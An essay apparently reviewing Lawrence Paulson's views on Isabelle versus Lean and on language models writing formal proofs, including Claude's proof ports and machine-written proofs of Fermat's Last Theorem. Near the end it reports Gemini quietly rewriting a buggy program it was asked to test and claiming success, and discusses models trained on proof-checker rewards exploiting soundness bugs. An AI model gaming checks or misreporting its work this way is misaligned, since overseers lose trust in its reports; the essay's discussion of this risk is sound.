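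In the Agda mailing list thread *Why dependent type theory?* (2020), Buzzard accepted that a lot of mathematics, especially from the 19th and early 20th centuries, needs no dependent types. He suspected that master's-level algebraic geometry and homological algebra were too inconvenient without them, but said he would love to be wrong.

ALEXANDRIA answers only part of this. It showed that Isabelle users can define schemes and prove one basic theorem about them, but not that they can build a large theory on top. Most of the project's other results are in combinatorics, number theory and analysis, which are not the fields Buzzard had doubts about. Meanwhile, Lean users completed the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalised a new theorem by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze in about a year and a half. Paulson himself calls it probably the most striking of their achievements.

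De Moura's evidence is incomplete too, because it does not show that dependent types mattered. He points out that three teams that built successful AI systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad all chose Lean, but Lean also gave them a large library and a programming language. Paulson says that his opponents have retreated from "you can't formalise mathematics without dependent types" to "dependent types give you nicer proofs", and never proved the second claim either.

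Neither Paulson nor de Moura offers a proper comparison of Isabelle and Lean, in which people would formalise the same material in both systems and measure the effort, the length and how well the formalisation survives later changes. Such a comparison could start from existing pairs of formalisations. For example, two groups in Cambridge formalised slightly different versions of Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a result about large graphs, at about the same time, one in Isabelle and one in Lean.

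Paulson also notes that Mathlib discourages dependent types. If so, dependent types may have contributed less to Lean's success than de Moura says, but Lean users can also avoid much of the trouble Paulson describes.

### Readable proofs and Sledgehammer

Here is a proof in Isar, Isabelle's language for structured proofs, that if a divides b and c, then it divides their sum. Isabelle's library already contains this fact, but it makes a short example. In both versions, `dvd` means "divides".

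```
lemma
  fixes a b c :: int
  assumes "a dvd b" and "a dvd c"
  shows "a dvd b + c"
proof -
  obtain k where k: "b = a * k"
    using assms(1) unfolding dvd_def by blast
  obtain m where m: "c = a * m"
    using assms(2) unfolding dvd_def by blast
  have "b + c = a * (k + m)"
    using k m by (simp add: distrib_left)
  then show ?thesis
    by (rule dvdI)
qed
```

And here is a tactic script for the same fact:

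```
lemma "a dvd b ==> a dvd c ==> a dvd b + c"
  for a b c :: int
  apply (unfold dvd_def)
  apply (erule exE)+
  apply (rule_tac x = "k + ka" in exI)
  apply (simp add: distrib_left)
  done
```

The script is shorter, but each line is an instruction for changing the current goal, and the goals appear only when someone runs it in Isabelle. Isabelle even generated the name `ka` while running the second instruction. A reader of the Isar version can ignore everything after `using` and `by` and still follow the argument: b = a × k and c = a × m, so b + c = a × (k + m).

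The difference is greater in longer proofs. Paulson's 2018 paper includes a 51-line HOL Light script for a theorem about projecting a punctured sphere onto a plane, and he admits that even HOL Light users would find the script unintelligible, apart from a few clues. His Isar translation states the intermediate sets and mappings. Some Isabelle proofs still need tactics, especially in program verification, where formulas can be a page long.

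A user writing in Isar has to think of the intermediate claims, but Sledgehammer can often justify them. It picks several hundred library facts that look relevant, translates them and the claim into a form that automatic provers accept, and runs several provers at once. If one finds a proof using, say, three of the facts, Sledgehammer discards the proof and keeps the list of those facts, minus any that turn out to be unnecessary. It then tries Isabelle's own proof methods with only those facts. One of these methods, Metis, is a much weaker prover, but it can succeed because the outside prover has already done the hard part of the search. The user gets back a short line that calls Metis with the facts it needs.

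Paulson (2022) recalls in *Sledgehammer* that the early translation was unsound and regularly led to proofs that failed when Isabelle ran them. Later developers fixed the translation.

In a typical example from the formalisation of schemes, Bordg and colleagues show that a prime ideal, a special kind of subset of a ring, cannot contain 1. They suppose that it does and claim that every x in the ring is then in the ideal. Metis proves this from the facts that x times 1 is x and that multiplying a member of an ideal by anything in the ring gives another member. The ideal is therefore the whole ring, which contradicts the definition of a prime ideal. When Sledgehammer fails, the user can add another intermediate claim and try again. In slides for the University of Cambridge's *Vampire Workshop 2024*, Paulson calls thinking up these claims the key skill.

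De Moura agrees that automation matters, and compares a good tactic to a powerful move in a game, but he disagrees with Paulson's view that dependent types make automation much harder. Paulson says that better-funded groups still haven't matched what Cambridge built with one £250,000 grant. Lean's developers point to `grind`, a tool that collects known facts, merges expressions it finds to be equal and passes arithmetic to specialised solvers. According to slides from the Lean FRO (2026), `grind` works directly with dependent types, without translating them into a simpler logic.

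Lean's `grind` shows that strong automation is possible with dependent types, but not that this automation is as good as Isabelle's. `grind` also differs from Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which searches the whole library and calls external provers. Running both on matching sets of goals would be more informative than either side's claims.

Readability has less to do with the logic. Paulson (2026) acknowledges in *Mizar* that Lean supports structured proofs too, but he thinks people use them too seldom, so his complaint is about Lean users' habits. De Moura cares more about readable definitions and theorem statements, because someone has to confirm that the theorem expresses what was intended. Whether people should also be able to read the proof is partly a matter of taste, at least for those who already trust the kernel.

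### Following the crowd

Paulson opens the Lean post by recalling the "cultism, insularity and conformity" that drove him from dependent types forty years ago. The history of other systems is better evidence for his case than this judgement about people. The Polish proof assistant Mizar developed behind the Iron Curtain with little Western contact. Its designers wanted a language close to ordinary mathematical writing, whereas de Bruijn had looked for the smallest language that could express mathematics. Isabelle's proof language, Isar, later borrowed heavily from Mizar, so Isabelle owes its readable proofs to a project that most Western researchers had not noticed until the 1990s.

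Isabelle's own users have converged as well: the system still supports many logics, but nearly everyone uses higher-order logic.

The argument for variety also gives an individual mathematician little reason to choose the less popular system. Paulson says people should "of course" use Lean if their colleagues know it and its library has what they need. He envies Lean's huge community and Blueprint tool, which helps a group plan a large formalisation and divide up the work.

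Lean's library is a lasting advantage. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians formalised the prime number theorem in Lean. Anyone can reuse the lemmas they added to the library, so Lean gets easier to use as more people use it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that by September researchers were even using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they had written it up in an explainable way. Time-stamping works best in a system that other people already accept.

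In his 2018 paper, Paulson called every formal calculus "ultimately a prison" and did not claim that higher-order logic was the best foundation. He wanted people to be able to move proofs between systems with their structure intact. If that became easy, the size of Lean's library would be a much weaker reason to choose Lean.

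## What Paulson says about large language models

Paulson has written little about language models on the blog. At least two posts discuss them, both as a side issue. "Finish your degree!" (2 July 2025) is advice to students with a section on AI and jobs, and "Why not just use Lean?" (23 April 2026) discusses AI only near the end. He leaves the subject out of other posts where it would fit, including his December 2025 forecast of the next decade of formal verification and his May 2026 post on Mizar.

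Paulson's fullest known statement on large language models is his talk *AI and Isabelle*. The slides are undated, but the programme of the online meeting where he gave the talk, AITPM's *Workshop on AI and Theorem Provers in Mathematics* (2026), dates it to 8 April 2026. He also gave a keynote at the Isabelle Workshop (2026) on 24 July about Isabelle's last 40 years "(and the next)", so the April slides may not be his latest statement on the subject.

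### From restating a theorem to porting proofs

In *Finish your degree!*, published in July, Paulson (2025) was sceptical, mostly about the hype. He compared AI to word processors and spreadsheets, which did not do away with secretaries and accountants. He pointed to unhappy customers of the language app Duolingo, and to lawyers who let a model write their court papers without checking for invented references. He asked whether AI still saves any time once someone has checked every word. But he also said he had lived long enough to "never say never" about new technology.

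In formal mathematics, a proof assistant does much of the checking. A week after that post, Paulson tried the free version of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, on an Isabelle problem. He had a theorem that a box keeps its volume under a shear, which slants the box by adding one coordinate of each point to another. His version was for vectors with numbered coordinates, and he wanted one for any Euclidean space, where each coordinate is the inner product of the vector with a basis vector.

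In an account quoted in *DeepSeek experiment* (humamalhusaini, 2025), Paulson says DeepSeek's first attempt was nearly right but clunky. After more prompting, it produced a statement that Isabelle accepted and that he thought was correct. He recalls that the same job had once taken him the better part of an hour. Isabelle's acceptance meant only that the statement was well formed, since it did not yet have a proof. Paulson didn't ask for the proof, which was long and complicated, and said he would be surprised if DeepSeek could port it. In reply, humamalhusaini raised a different problem, that most of these models take in material from anywhere regardless of its licence.

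By April 2026 Paulson was reporting that Claude could port whole proofs. Both the models and the tools had improved. DeepSeek had only written text for Paulson to test, but by then Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan of Amazon Web Services had released software that lets a language model operate Isabelle directly, so it can try a step, see the result and try again.

### The cases in the talk

The best-documented case is Feuerbach's theorem, which says, among other things, that the circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides touches the circle inscribed in the triangle. Claude translated a HOL Light proof of it into Isabelle largely automatically, but needed hints, including the intermediate goals that HOL Light displays. The proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500, and Paulson blames verbose and needless calculations. He cut it to 900 lines, partly by automatic means.

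The original avoids some of this work by using symmetry. Its first lemma, about two circles, begins by showing that one may assume the first is no larger than the second. Paulson says that Claude's proofs often contain duplicated or symmetrical arguments. Some of the extra length is probably a difference of style, though, because HOL Light scripts are terse and structured Isabelle proofs state their intermediate claims.

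The optional stopping theorem went more smoothly. It compares two rules for quitting a game that is fair or favours the player, where both rules take effect within a fixed number of rounds. If one rule never takes effect before the other, its expected winnings are at least as high. Claude ported the theorem from Lean within hours and without help, along with two entries from Lean's library that the theorem depends on. Paulson said of the result, "I have no idea whether it is correct".

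He doesn't explain the doubt on the slide. Isabelle had presumably accepted the proof, so the likely worry is whether the definitions mean what they should. For example, a quitting rule must use only the results so far. If Claude's definition had let the rule look ahead, a player could quit just before the first loss, so the theorem would be false and Claude could not have proved it. But if the definition had allowed only rules that fix the round in advance, such as "quit after ten rounds", the theorem would be true but much weaker than the real one, and Isabelle would accept the proof without revealing the problem.

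Paulson found the Ramsey number R(3,6) = 18 "much harder" than his other experiments at that stage, which included a topology theorem he had formalised by pasting in the textbook proof a few lines at a time. The equation means that in any group of 18 people, either three all know one another or six are all strangers, and that 17 people are not enough to guarantee this. He did not try the part about 17 people, because Claude would have had to read a diagram and analyse it for groups of acquaintances.

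Paulson worked with Claude on the isoperimetric theorem (a circle encloses the largest area for its perimeter). He stopped it when it went wrong, gave it hints and did parts of the job by hand. Overall, he found Claude good with Lean proofs and LaTeX, the format mathematicians use for papers, and weaker with PDF files and HOL Light.

Fifteen days after the talk, in the Lean post, Paulson wrote that AI can "easily translate" legible structured proofs between proof assistants, so people no longer need to worry about which one they choose. His own cases only partly support this. The Feuerbach port needed a lot of help, though its source was not a structured proof, and he couldn't vouch for the port that ran without help.

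### A topology textbook in nineteen days

Paulson opened the talk with a much larger project by Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning. Urban used language models to autoformalise James Munkres's textbook *Topology*, that is, to translate its ordinary mathematical text into checked formal proofs. He did this first for the Megalodon system and later for HOL Light and Isabelle. The talk's abstract describes this as "an entire topology textbook", but on the slides Paulson says "a large portion", which is more accurate.

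The Isabelle version covers 39 sections, about 240 pages, without the exercises, according to Kaliszyk (2026) in *Formal Proof with AI*. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote a skeleton with placeholders, and Claude Opus 4.6 then replaced the placeholders with proofs. Both ran in an automated loop with occasional human steering. In 19 active days, they turned 7,956 lines of source into 78,277 lines of Isabelle.

For comparison, Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that, as a rule of thumb, formalising a page of an undergraduate textbook by hand took forty hours. At that rate, 240 pages would take one person about five years.

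The number of definitions also grew, from 76 in the source to 182 in Isabelle, and a reader has to check them to know whether this is really Munkres's topology. The source has 109 theorems and the Isabelle version has 693 proved statements, but these add less work for the reader. Most of them must be intermediate results, which the reader can skip because Isabelle has checked them.

### Proofs and compiled code

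In the talk, Paulson asks what people should do with their "heaps of machine-generated proofs", and concludes that they must inspect them and make them readable. In the 1950s, programmers began to run machine code written by compilers without looking at it. Paulson considers whether mathematicians could treat proofs written by AI in the same way, but rejects the idea for four reasons.

The first is that programming languages are precise, while mathematical texts contain gaps and errors. A compiler's input determines what its output should do, but a model formalising a textbook has to decide what the author meant, and it may decide wrongly. This is a good reason to check definitions and theorem statements, but a weaker reason to read the proofs, because the kernel rejects the step if the model fills a gap in an argument badly. The reason also doesn't quite fit the optional stopping theorem,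 where Claude translated Lean code that was already precise. That case lacked a guarantee about the translator. Engineers can test a compiler on thousands of programs, or even verify it as with CompCert, and then rely on it for the next program, but nobody has a comparable guarantee for Claude.

Paulson next argues that formal proofs, unlike machine code, can be readable. That's true, and his experience supports it. He says Claude writes idiomatic structured proofs with sensible names, and that Sledgehammer makes them easy to tidy. This shows that people can make these proofs readable, but whether they should depends on what they would gain.

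He then asks, "What if the LLM exploits some soundness bug?" The false Lean proofs that appeared later in 2026 show that this was a reasonable worry, although reading every proof to guard against it takes a lot of work.

Paulson's last reason is that "we demand more from a proof than 'computer says OK'". His whole argument depends on this view of what proofs are for. Someone who wants a proof to explain a theorem will agree with him, but someone who wants to know that a program won't crash may be quite happy with a proof that a computer has checked.

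Martin Kleppmann, who wrote the blog's guest post on distributed systems, had taken the opposite view in December 2025. He predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Once a model could write code and prove that it met its specification, he expected that nobody would need to read the code, just as nobody reads a compiler's output. People would still have to get the specification right.

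The two disagree less than the shared analogy suggests, because Kleppmann was writing about software and Paulson mostly about mathematics, and few people look for insight in a proof that a program handles its memory correctly. The model must still prove things about the right program. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a sorting program that contained a deliberate mistake. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success. A model could do the same with a proof, so Kleppmann's prediction needs a mechanical check that the code someone runs is the code the model verified.

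### Reading at the scale of late 2026

Paulson was talking about proofs of about a thousand lines. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the proof is 13 million lines long. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days. Anthropic reports that people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal.

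A reader needs little more than that line to know what the agents proved. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, whose definitions people have used for years. If Claude wrongly defined an elliptic curve, one of the objects the proof relies on, partway through, either the later steps would fail, or they would succeed using the unusual object it had defined and the final theorem would still follow from the axioms.

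This changes when people reuse the intermediate results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* counts 30,300 theorems proved along the way, 29,500 of them used in the final proof. Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise the theorem by hand, said in a statement quoted in a forum thread started by jlebar (2026) that such work is now "robust enough to be built upon". Anyone who builds on one of these theorems needs to know that its definitions are the standard ones. The amount of reading therefore depends on how much people reuse, and little on the length of the proof. One commenter on the LessWrong post sensibly writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are at least not deliberate.

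At this scale, rechecking a proof by machine is a much better defence against soundness bugs than reading it. Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering, reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow has 470,000 lines, and that rechecking it takes between 212 seconds and 15 minutes. A second checker with different code is unlikely to have the same bug as the first. Stored proof objects, which Paulson calls a waste of memory, make this kind of check straightforward, so language models have strengthened the case for keeping them, as Lean does. Isabelle can produce proof objects too, but it doesn't normally keep them.

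Some experts already rely on the checker alone. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein observed in February 2026 that people with enough confidence in proof-checking software had been "happily letting LLMs write proofs". Bernstein's example was textbook proofs that a model had translated into HOL Light, a proof checker that has survived unusually intense audits.

Understanding is a better reason to read a proof, and others agree with Paulson on this. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. By that standard, 13 million checked lines are worth little until somebody learns something from them. Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat proof, only what formalisation can now do.

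But it doesn't follow that mathematicians should decipher such proofs. Someone who works out a proof also learns which order to explain it in and what notation suits it, and this shows in the finished paper. A machine's proof can be correct without being well ordered or using suitable notation. It may also contain a lot that is unnecessary. Shape of Code, a blog on software engineering, describes a small tool that makes random changes to a Lean proof and keeps those that Lean still accepts. It made 13 such changes to one short example, perhaps because the proof contained dead code or bounds that were looser than necessary. Fermat's Last Theorem already has a published human proof, and a mathematician would learn more from that than from a machine's.

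The case for deciphering a machine's proof is stronger when no other proof exists. Computational Complexity reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. If checking now comes before explanation, someone still has to write the explanation, which is close to what Paulson wants when he asks people to take the time to create "proofs we can be proud of". They could start with the proofs that contain a new idea and leave the routine ones to the checker. A language model could do much of the rewriting, as Claude may have done when the Feuerbach proof shrank from 1,500 lines to 900.

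### Interest from AI safety writers

The LessWrong post is mainly a warning to people who hope to train very powerful AI by rewarding a model whenever a proof checker accepts its proof. This training gives the model an incentive to find bugs and misleading definitions. The post's advice is to treat the writer of a proof as an AI that may be looking for loopholes, not as a competent colleague.

A commenter recommends Paulson's January 2026 post on broken proofs to readers who enjoyed this post. Both are about proofs that pass the checker but still mislead. A single comment is little evidence of how widely people in AI safety read the blog.

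Paulson does not discuss AI risk or alignment in his posts on language models, his account of the DeepSeek experiment or the April talk. He comes closest with the question about a model exploiting a soundness bug, where his concern is whether the proof is any good.
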